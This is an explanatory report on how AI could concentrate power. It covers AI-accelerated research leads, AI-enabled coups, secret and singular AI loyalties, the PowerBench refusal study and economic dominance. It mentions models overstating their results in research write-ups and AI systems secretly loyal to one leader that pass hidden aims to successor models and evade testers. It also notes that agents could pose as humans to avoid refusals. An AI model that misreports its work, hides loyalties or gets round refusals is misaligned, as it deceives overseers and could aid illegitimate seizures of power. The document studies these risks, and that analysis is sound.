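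Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has been more cautious. It announced in November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, but said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

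In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

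These findings are compatible, because a company can get twice as much done if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people supply most of the ideas. But as AI takes over more of the routine work, finding good ideas becomes the bottleneck, and the models in Epoch AI's experiment did badly at that. However, the experiment covered one problem on a budget that was tiny by a leading developer's standards, and stronger models have come out since.

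Twice the earlier pace is also much slower than ten times. If the index rose at 28 points a year, a three-month lead would be worth 7 points, less than the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. METR measured progress on particular kinds of tasks, so its estimate may not carry over to the index. The speed-up also hasn't let Anthropic pull well ahead of OpenAI, at least judging by their released models. This suggests OpenAI is getting similar benefits from AI, or has made up for the difference in some other way.

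A runaway lead therefore looks possible but not likely on present evidence. It would become much more likely if AI started producing research ideas as good as those of the best human researchers, particularly if one company got there first and kept it secret.

### What helps others to catch up

Ideas are hard to keep secret. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced their own versions within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

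Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying probably couldn't make up for having only a tenth of the computing power. Leading companies can copy their competitors too, especially when those competitors publish their models. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but they move in both directions, and the richest companies pay the most. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

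The most effective kind of copying seems to be *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, made the same accusation against Moonshot. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for much but not all of a tenfold shortage of computing power. It works less well when the model being trained is small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while a fairly large model distilled from it scored 73% and a very small one 29%. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can refuse.

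Training is also becoming more efficient. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch AI stresses that the figure for o1 is speculative. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open-weight models have already reached the frontier and that expensive training runs no longer give a company a lasting advantage. He has a point about everyday tasks, for which cheap models are often good enough. But later measurements don't support his claim about the frontier, where open-weight models remained months behind. More efficient methods also help rich companies, which can apply them with ten times as many chips.

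Open release is the most direct way to spread AI capability, but it depends on companies continuing to choose it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released its new flagship model, Muse Spark, with closed weights. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. A few decisions like these could widen or narrow the gap considerably.

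### What could widen the gap

The leaders' most obvious advantage is money. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. US export controls also limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, though some smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run because China may learn to make better chips.

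So far, companies with fewer chips have been able to make up for it by hiring clever people. If AI did most of the research, a company with more chips could run more automated researchers as well as more experiments, so the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in computing power didn't.

Secrecy would widen the gap. Until now, companies have generally had to sell their best models to pay for the next ones, which lets competitors study and distil them. If a model became more valuable as an in-house researcher than as a product, its owner would have a reason to stop selling it. Companies already hide some details of their AI-assisted research, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

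A financial crash could also concentrate the industry. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. He compares this to what happened to the railroads. America's railroads consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

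If AI funding crashed, the largest technology companies would be well placed to buy struggling developers. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that these companies can absorb short-term losses on AI and earn money from renting computing power to other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on capability but own few chips, so losing their funding could leave them dependent on the companies that rent them computing power, or owned by them. Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would remain available.

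A crash would probably also slow AI progress, and by Cotra's arithmetic, a lead of a few months is worth less when progress is slower. Wheeler's scenario is therefore nearly the opposite of Cotra's. She describes one company pulling away because progress is extremely fast, while he describes progress disappointing investors and control of AI passing to a few companies that could afford to buy whichever company had built the best model.

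## How could a few people turn control of AI into control of a country?

AI could shift political power to the few people who control it by doing the jobs of soldiers and officials, though owning the best AI doesn't by itself put anyone in charge of an army or a tax office. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or change sides. If AI did their jobs, nobody would be in a position to refuse.

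### Why rulers need other people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government suddenly. In an executive coup, someone who already leads the government gradually removes the checks on their own power, often by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. Venezuela, for example, had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though it is hard to say exactly when it became so.

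Military plotters often command only a small part of the army. To explain how they can still win, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. A coup therefore succeeds if soldiers expect it to succeed. This is why plotters have so often captured radio stations. If they announce their victory and nobody contradicts them, each unit may conclude that all the others have accepted the new government.

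A minority could win a coup even if every officer in the army preferred the existing government, because each officer also wants to avoid backing the losing side. Suppose an officer would suffer a large loss, L, for backing the losing side, and dislikes the plotters by an amount d, measured on the same scale. If the coup succeeds with probability p, the officer's expected loss is pL from backing the government and (1 − p)L + d from backing the plotters. The officer does better by joining the plotters if p > ½ + d/(2L). If d is a fifth of L, that means any chance of success above 60%.

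In mature democracies, soldiers are usually loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so p starts close to zero. According to an article published by the London School of Economics, officers also have less reason to remove a leader whom voters can remove, and coups often lead to sanctions and the loss of foreign aid. Davidson thinks executive coups are a more realistic danger in these countries. In 2025 he gave the example of Hungary, whose government had gradually removed checks on its power.

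Plotters still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country.

Dictators also have trouble finding good staff. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. So dictators tend to choose loyal people over talented ones, and govern badly as a result.

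### What changes if AI can do the work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. With enough such AI, a general might not need to win over other officers, and a president might not need officials willing to break the law. After seizing control, either could even replace the people who had helped.

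Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce could be. They suggest that by 2030 the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, more than 50 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Together, these chips could perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) AI workers at human speed.

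The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, so this is a very rough estimate. But even the lower figure is large. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, and the average American works about 1,800, so a million AI workers could work as many hours as nearly 5 million people.

Running a country also takes physical work, such as guarding buildings and repairing power lines. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They acknowledge that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task. A ruler could therefore probably replace analysts and administrators well before soldiers.

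None of this was possible with the AI of 2025, as Davidson and colleagues said at the time. Models have improved enormously since then, but in November 2026 the best ones still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff, and they are not ready to run a ministry by themselves.

Some governments are keen to replace officials with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and politicians often promise more automation than they deliver.

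Gunitsky also quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who likes her network's artificial newsreaders partly because the police can't arrest them. The newsreaders also won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### AI that obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI could make coups more likely. In one, which they call *singular loyalty*, an institution's AI systems might obey its leader personally, even when the leader breaks the law.

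Control of AI could become control of a country without a conspiracy. Suppose a government rushes to buy military robots because a rival is doing the same. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable for the robots to follow that person's orders. The designers train them to obey both the commander and the law, but never decide which should take priority. Nobody discovers the problem until the commander gives an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that, under current American law, it might be legal to build robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

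Engineers at an AI company might want its AI systems to refuse unethical requests, while managers insist that they refuse only illegal ones, because further restrictions would slow down the work. The systems might then help the chief executive with something legal that made a later coup easier.

Davidson and colleagues expect considerable resistance to singular loyalty, particularly in the armed forces. Generals tend to be cautious about autonomous weapons, journalists would investigate, and officials might resign. But competition could overcome this caution. Cotra argues that every country's military will eventually depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI. A government that believed it was about to fall behind might see a coup as a remote risk.

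A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army to take over a country. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the other forces stayed out. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems could be enough if they obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Automation could also make coups harder. Human soldiers may abandon a government they like because they think it has lost. A robot that reliably defended the constitution whatever the odds would have, in effect, an infinitely large d in the calculation above, so no radio announcement could make it switch sides. Much therefore depends on what designers tell the other 90% to do in a crisis. Telling them to do nothing would help the plotters, even though it sounds safe.

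### Limits on automated rule

Gunitsky doubts that dictators can escape their dependence on other people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler usually can't judge whether the engineers are doing this honestly. Dishonest engineers could delay a warning about a rebellion or make a recognition system fail at a crucial moment. A dictator who replaced thousands of officials with AI might end up depending on a few dozen specialists.

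Russia already treats such people as hard to replace. Gunitsky writes that after many of them fled in 2022, the government deferred their military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their employers from taxes.

Most autocracies also can't build frontier models, so they have to rent them from foreigners. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. An autocrat whose police relied on those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

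These are good reasons to doubt that a small dictatorship could soon automate itself. They are weaker for the United States and China, which have their own developers. The argument about engineers also depends on AI continuing to need them. Gunitsky thinks it will for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who disagrees. If AI systems could maintain one another, there might be no one left who could refuse.

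Loyal AI could help with an executive coup even if it never controlled a weapon, because it could read messages, track people's movements and pick out likely opponents. But Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that a government using AI to predict who is dangerous must either punish many innocent people or miss many real opponents.

Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are plotting against the government, and an AI system correctly flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would find 4,950 plotters, along with about 500,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would create many new enemies. A stricter system that flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would reduce the false alarms to about 5,000, but if it caught only 60% of the plotters, 2,000 would remain free.

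Anastasopoulos and Lian think China's government swings between these two errors, cracking down at sensitive moments and then loosening controls when people react badly. Their example is its strict covid controls, which it abruptly relaxed in December 2022 after nationwide protests. This example is only loosely about AI, since local officials enforced the lockdowns. But the basic problem would apply to any system that makes mistakes, especially when real plotters are rare.

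Better AI would make fewer mistakes, and a ruler who no longer needed the public's cooperation might not mind punishing innocent people. The dilemma therefore constrains governments most when they still depend on human workers and soldiers.

Officials also dislike being watched. Gunitsky describes a Chinese AI system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The system made disloyalty easier to detect, but officials still had enough power to get rid of it.

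### Secret loyalties

Singular loyalty might be visible to everyone, but a *secret loyalty* is harder to deal with because an army or ministry could install an AI system without knowing whom it really served. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies and projects, who are best placed to build one into a system.

Unlike a human spy, a disloyal AI can be copied, and a company might run millions of AI workers derived from the same few models. If AI systems do most of the work of designing new ones, a disloyal generation could also pass its hidden aims on to the next. A chief executive who had already replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI might be able to start this process without any other human finding out.

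Researchers have built experimental models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, so the idea has some experimental support. A 2026 study found that planted loyalties were hard to detect by testing a model from the outside. But using a hidden loyalty to take over a country would be much harder than hiding it from testers.

The plotter would have to hide the AI's loyalty from colleagues, some of whom might examine the training data or the finished model. That loyalty would have to survive any further training, including training by the customer. The armed forces would then have to buy the system and give it enough control over weapons to make a coup possible. The plotter could hardly rehearse the coup, and if one AI system revealed its loyalty too early, it could expose the plan.

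These obstacles are serious as long as many people work on the models and the testers have good AI of their own. They would be much weaker if one company were far ahead and employed very few people.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The remaining risk factor is that only a few people might be able to use the most powerful AI. A president, for example, might use it in a long struggle with the courts and the legislature. Davidson told AXRP about one such struggle in Venezuela, where opponents jailed the head of state for a time, but he got out and won re-election. If the president's side alone had superhuman advice on law, strategy and public opinion, it might win far more of these contests, even if the AI controlled no soldiers.

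Davidson and colleagues also consider more direct uses. A group with exclusive access might break into the military's AI systems, or develop new weapons without employing scientists who could report it. Either would require the group's AI to be far ahead of its opponents'. The leading companies are currently only months apart, although a few months could matter much more if progress became very fast.

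Exclusive access can begin without bad intentions. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it also meant few people could use the model. A leader within a company or government could similarly cite security as a reason to keep the best AI away from colleagues.

Even with excellent advice, however, a president may face judges who won't approve a plan and soldiers who won't carry it out. Secret weapons programmes need factories, materials and electricity, which other people might notice. Exclusive access would therefore be most dangerous when combined with loyal AI that could act on the plans.

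*AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the report by Davidson and colleagues, ends with an invented example of such a combination. In 2030, the US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and outside testers can't find anything wrong with them. The military installs this AI in its drones, tanks and communications networks. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

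For this to happen, many people would have to make mistakes. The government gives Reeves far too much authority, nobody stops him from replacing his staff, and the military depends on a single supplier. But these mistakes aren't independent. Once Reeves has removed the researchers, he can plant the loyalty more easily, and once his AI is far ahead of everyone else's, outsiders are less likely to find it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the chance of this happening. If the AI kept power for itself instead of giving it to Reeves, this would be an AI takeover.

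### Would AI refuse to help?

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests for help seizing power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. It used 576 such requests, in settings ranging from families and workplaces to governments. Another 192 requests would not shift power but involved things that models tend to refuse for other reasons, such as dark fiction.

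| Type of request | What would happen | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user doesn't gain it | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests | No power changes hands | 20.3% |

Every model refused requests for power grabs more often than requests for disempowerment, and those more often than requests for self-empowerment. The refusal rate for power grabs rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The comparison requests showed no such increase, which suggests that the models were responding to the threat to society and not just to the scale of the topic.

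The models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society, but none of the requests involved harmful or illegal methods. A higher refusal rate isn't always better, because taking power can be legitimate. An opposition party that wins an election takes power from the people who had it, and there is nothing wrong with an AI system helping it to campaign.

The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, so someone refused by one model could try another. Martorell and colleagues also found that models were more likely to refuse users who identified themselves as AI agents. This might hinder a plot run by AI staff, unless the agents pretended to be human.

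Each test consisted of one request and one answer, so it couldn't show whether a persistent user would eventually get help, or whether a model would notice that a series of innocent-looking tasks added up to a coup. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on made refusals less common on average. They also didn't measure how good the models' help was, only whether they gave it.

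Refusals would do least to stop company leaders and governments, the groups Davidson and colleagues fear most. A company's leaders can train a version of their model that doesn't refuse, and a government might order a company to supply one. PowerBench measures the help available to ordinary users, who are rarely in a position to stage a coup.

### Economic dominance

A few people could also come to control a country without seizing anything. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, described one possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and the candidate who promises voters the most generous benefits wins. People don't object, because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

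One argument for expecting something like this is the *intelligence curse*, a name that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine popularised in 2025. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. Oil money can free a government from depending on its taxpayers, and revenue from AI companies could do the same.

Suppose AI replaces most paid work in a country over 20 years. Income tax revenue falls, and the government makes up the difference by taxing a few AI companies. Those companies can then threaten to invest elsewhere if ministers displease them. Spending on schools no longer helps the economy much, because graduates have few jobs to go to. Citizens can still vote, but most can no longer strike because they have no paid work.

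Workers still receive a large share of income. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world spends around $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of the world economy. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits also make up roughly half of gross domestic income.

Labour's share of American income has fallen in recent decades, but the fall started long before companies could use AI to replace many workers, and economists disagree about its causes, so it isn't evidence that the intelligence curse has begun. AI companies are also still small compared with what the world spends on labour. Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 was $30 billion, or 0.06% of that spending.

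The comparison with oil also has a weakness. Norway found a lot of oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote. Citizens who stopped being economically useful might keep their influence as long as elections were fair and determined who held power. The intelligence curse gives governments a motive to ignore their citizens, but they would still need a way to do so without being removed from power.

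A company or country might also become so rich that other institutions could no longer constrain it. 80,000 Hours calls this "outgrowing the world". Suppose a company earned 1% of the world's income, which none does today, and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. The ratio of its income to everyone else's would start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of about 1.46 each year (1.5 ÷ 1.03). The company would earn as much as the rest of the world combined after about 12 years, and 99% of all income after about 24.

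No company is likely to keep that up for so long. It would need customers and suppliers, who would take some of the gains, and governments could tax it or break it up. Rivals would also copy its technology. 80,000 Hours accepts many such complications, but thinks outgrowing the world might be possible for a well-coordinated group that kept a monopoly on the best AI. It also says the leader in AI might be the first to claim resources in space, though it isn't sure this would bring a lasting advantage.

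### Control over what people know

People can't resist a concentration of power they don't know about, and companies and governments may have good reasons for secrecy. As 80,000 Hours points out, it may be hard to tell the public what a system can do without revealing how to build or misuse it. And if AI progress becomes very fast, people without the best AI may not understand what is happening in time to respond.

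80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical council of officials and executives that oversees American AI development. An AI company called Apex provides the council's computer systems. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict a collapse and a Chinese victory in AI. Citizens ask their own AI assistants about the merger, but Apex or Paradox made most of those too. The answers favour the merger, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

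Nobody in this story uses force or cancels an election, but it requires almost everyone to get information from the same two companies and to trust it. In reality, people also listen to friends, journalists and foreign broadcasters, and some use open-weight models, which no company can secretly change once they have been downloaded. Someone would probably point out that Apex's own systems had produced the forecasts.

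AI might also make voters harder to fool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use it to check whether the evidence supports a politician's claims and whether the politician used to say something different. At present, these checks take more time and expertise than most voters have. How much AI would help depends on whether citizens could choose between assistants made by different companies, and whether any of those companies stood to gain from a particular answer.

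80,000 Hours thinks that interfering with information probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself. It could make the other routes easier, by keeping a secret loyalty hidden for longer or by persuading voters that a company's dominance was good for them. Money would also help, because a very rich company could buy news organisations and pay lobbyists.

### How likely is each route?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Forethought's newsletter published the estimate in November 2026.

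Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest risks are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. In the first case, the autocrat would already have gained control of a country by ordinary means, so wouldn't need a coup, and would use AI to extend that control to the rest of the world.

Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, the main obstacle is the company's own government, which could notice the threat and step in. Governments already have soldiers, police and the legal authority to use them.

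The numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. Another well-informed person could easily arrive at 5% or 50%.

The conditions also matter a lot. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 60% chance that alignment would then be solved, would multiply 0.7 × 0.6 × 23% and get just under 10%. They would then add some risk from futures in which the conditions don't hold. For example, Davidson and colleagues think people might stage a coup using AI that only seemed aligned, and succeed until the AI turned on them.

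The 23% estimate is for a tiny group controlling the whole future. A few people might take over one country without getting any further, so the chance of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world could be well above that, especially if it includes countries where coups are already common.

The low figure for company leaders depends on governments noticing the danger and acting in time. That assumption seems reasonable while thousands of people work at these companies and rivals are close behind. It would be less reasonable if the government relied on the company's AI for information about what the company was doing.

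## Is concentration just another kind of misuse?

A general who uses AI to overthrow a government is misusing it, so some people treat dangerous concentration as misuse by someone unusually powerful. Others reply that concentration can do harm even if nobody intends harm or breaks a law. The first view fits coups well, but it is harder to apply to monopolies won fairly and to honest mistakes.

### Amodei's two kinds of misuse

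In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, divides the dangers of AI into five groups: AI systems that pursue their own aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast progress.

He worries more about small actors causing destruction and large actors seizing power. To seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone who might resist, so the actors most likely to do it are those who already have the most power or the best access to AI. To cause destruction, an attacker only needs a weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against, so even weak actors, who are far more numerous, can be dangerous.

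Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they knew how. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one would release it is about 0.01%. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, the chance rises to about 63%. Amodei thinks the danger today is even lower than the first figure suggests, because people with the necessary training usually have careers and a lot to lose. But giving ten million people the same ability wouldn't help any one of them overpower the rest.

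Amodei says we should worry about seizures of power "likely substantially more" than about destruction by small groups. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and finally AI companies. He acknowledges that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to make this list. He ranks companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, which means much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. nonplus also estimated that most of the risk comes from heads of government.

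Amodei doesn't count all concentration as misuse, however. He discusses extreme wealth under economic disruption, and warns that a small group could control government policy through its influence while ordinary people lose their economic leverage. Extreme wealth can accumulate without anyone misusing AI. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was equal to about 2% of America's annual output, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing.

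### Harm without a villain

Amodei is also uneasy about power in the AI industry becoming concentrated by accident, according to Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental*. As an earlier example of corporate power, Angelo recalls that railroad companies in the United States and Canada introduced four time zones across the continent on November 18, 1883. Congress didn't write time zones into American law until 1918. The railroads' decision was sensible, but it changed the time of day for millions of people who had no say in it.

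The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Someone who agrees with Pettit can object to a company or ruler having unchecked power even if it hasn't mistreated anyone.

Someone who cares only about how people's lives go will see concentration as a risk factor, like high blood pressure. It matters because of what it may lead to. But even on this view, the harm could come from carelessness or bad luck rather than misuse.

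### Five cases

One way to test the two views is to remove one feature of a harmful case at a time and ask whether the harm would still happen. The table covers harmful intent, lawbreaking, access to AI, and a lack of accountability, meaning nobody can make the person in charge explain a decision, stop, or put things right.

| Case | Harmful intent | Lawbreaking | Access to AI | Lack of accountability |
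|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist with a downloaded model | Essential | Present, but not the cause | Essential if the terrorist couldn't manage without AI | Minor |
| A laboratory head who plans a coup | Essential | Present, but not the cause | Essential that few others have comparable AI | Essential |
| An elected leader who uses AI surveillance under a valid law | Makes it worse | None | Essential | Main cause |
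| A company that wins a monopoly fairly | None | None | Main cause, as customers have no alternative | Main cause |
| A well-meaning sole owner who makes one large mistake | None | None | Main cause, as everyone relies on one system | Makes it worse |

Misuse can happen without concentration. Suppose a terrorist downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to plan an attack. The attack is possible partly because AI is widely available. The same download would harm nobody if the terrorist didn't want to kill. Stricter punishments would do little to deter the attack, because murder is already illegal and a terrorist who expects to die doesn't fear prison.

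A laboratory head who tries to take over the country with a model that only the company has is a case of both misuse and concentration. There would be no coup without the head's ambition, but the coup might fail if rivals had equally good AI or if colleagues could see what the head was doing. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways". Such a commitment would make a plot harder to hide, provided that someone could check whether the company was keeping it.

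The elected leader is harder to classify. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out many citizens' loyalties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei adds that American law already lets the government buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

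Suppose the leader sincerely wants to use the surveillance to catch criminals. People may still become afraid to talk to journalists, and the next leader will inherit a list of the government's critics. The surveillance would be much less dangerous if courts had to approve each search and the law expired unless the legislature renewed it. Without such checks, even a valid law offers little protection. So the main problem is the lack of accountability, though a leader who wanted to crush the opposition would make it much worse.

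A company could gain a monopoly because customers choose its AI as the best and its rivals go out of business. American competition law generally allows a firm to win a monopoly by making a better product, and customers may be better off at first. The trouble starts when the company raises its prices, or when ministers stop regulating it because their departments can't work without it. It would be odd to call high prices a misuse of AI. If customers could easily switch to another supplier, most of the problem would disappear.

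Suppose only one AI system is good enough to advise hospitals on drug doses, and its owner wants to help people. A faulty update could still make hospitals everywhere give patients too much of a common drug. Concentration needn't make such a mistake more likely. If each owner of a system like this has a 10% chance of making a serious error in a given year, then with one owner there is a 10% chance that every hospital gets the dose wrong that year. With ten owners who each serve a tenth of the hospitals and make errors independently, the average number of affected hospitals is the same, but the chance that all of them are affected in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. With ten owners, doctors could also compare results across hospitals, notice the problem and switch to a better system.

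Ten owners would be worse than one, however, if one error anywhere would harm everyone, as an escaped virus might. If each owner independently had a 10% chance of making an error, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Concentration is therefore not just a kind of misuse, since the monopoly and the mistake involve no misuse. But concentration and misuse overlap most in a deliberate seizure of power, where the stakes are highest. Someone who worries only about dictatorship could reasonably treat concentration as misuse most of the time.

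Treating concentration as a kind of misuse is a problem because harmful intent may come late. A company might win its position fairly and only later get a chief executive who wants to rule. Someone watching for misuse would see nothing wrong until then, when it might be too late to stop it. People worried about concentration would therefore want checks in place earlier, while the company was still behaving well.

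### Who restrains the gatekeeper?

Most safeguards against misuse rely on a gatekeeper, usually the company that made the model. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors conversations, bans suspicious customers and keeps the weights private. Relying on the company makes sense when the threat is a terrorist, who is far less trustworthy, but it doesn't help if the threat is the company's own leadership, which can remove the safeguards for itself. Some safeguards even add to the company's power, because monitoring conversations to catch terrorists could also show it what politicians and journalists are working on.

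Davidson and colleagues recommend some measures that don't assume a trustworthy gatekeeper. As well as enforcing rules against misuse, they want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that if one supplier's leader were planning a coup, the government would still have AI from another.

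Even honest gatekeepers may make bad decisions, because they don't know enough about their customers. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that a developer may understand its model's dangers best but doesn't know each customer's contracts, local laws and approval procedures. The developer also doesn't bear the full consequences when a decision goes wrong, which Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang proposes that developers keep strong control over the release of dangerous capabilities, but that the organisation using the AI have the final say over particular actions, such as changing a live computer system or sending confidential data to an outsider.

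Wang works for a private company and recommends a method from Wang's own earlier research, so the proposal isn't disinterested. It also works best when the organisation using the AI suffers from its own mistakes, as a bank does when it approves a bad payment and loses money. A government that spies on its critics may lose nothing, because the critics are the ones harmed. Wang's proposal would give customers some protection against an overbearing AI company but would do little about the elected leader.

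Giving the government power over AI companies creates a similar problem, because the government becomes a gatekeeper too. An official who can block any model could punish a company whose owner criticises the president. In his June essay, Amodei worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. He would have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

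As an example of a check on companies, Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. A trust is probably a weaker check than a court or a strong competitor, because the company designed it.

### What laws and company policies cover

The main rules for frontier developers deal mostly with misuse and loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks:

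- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

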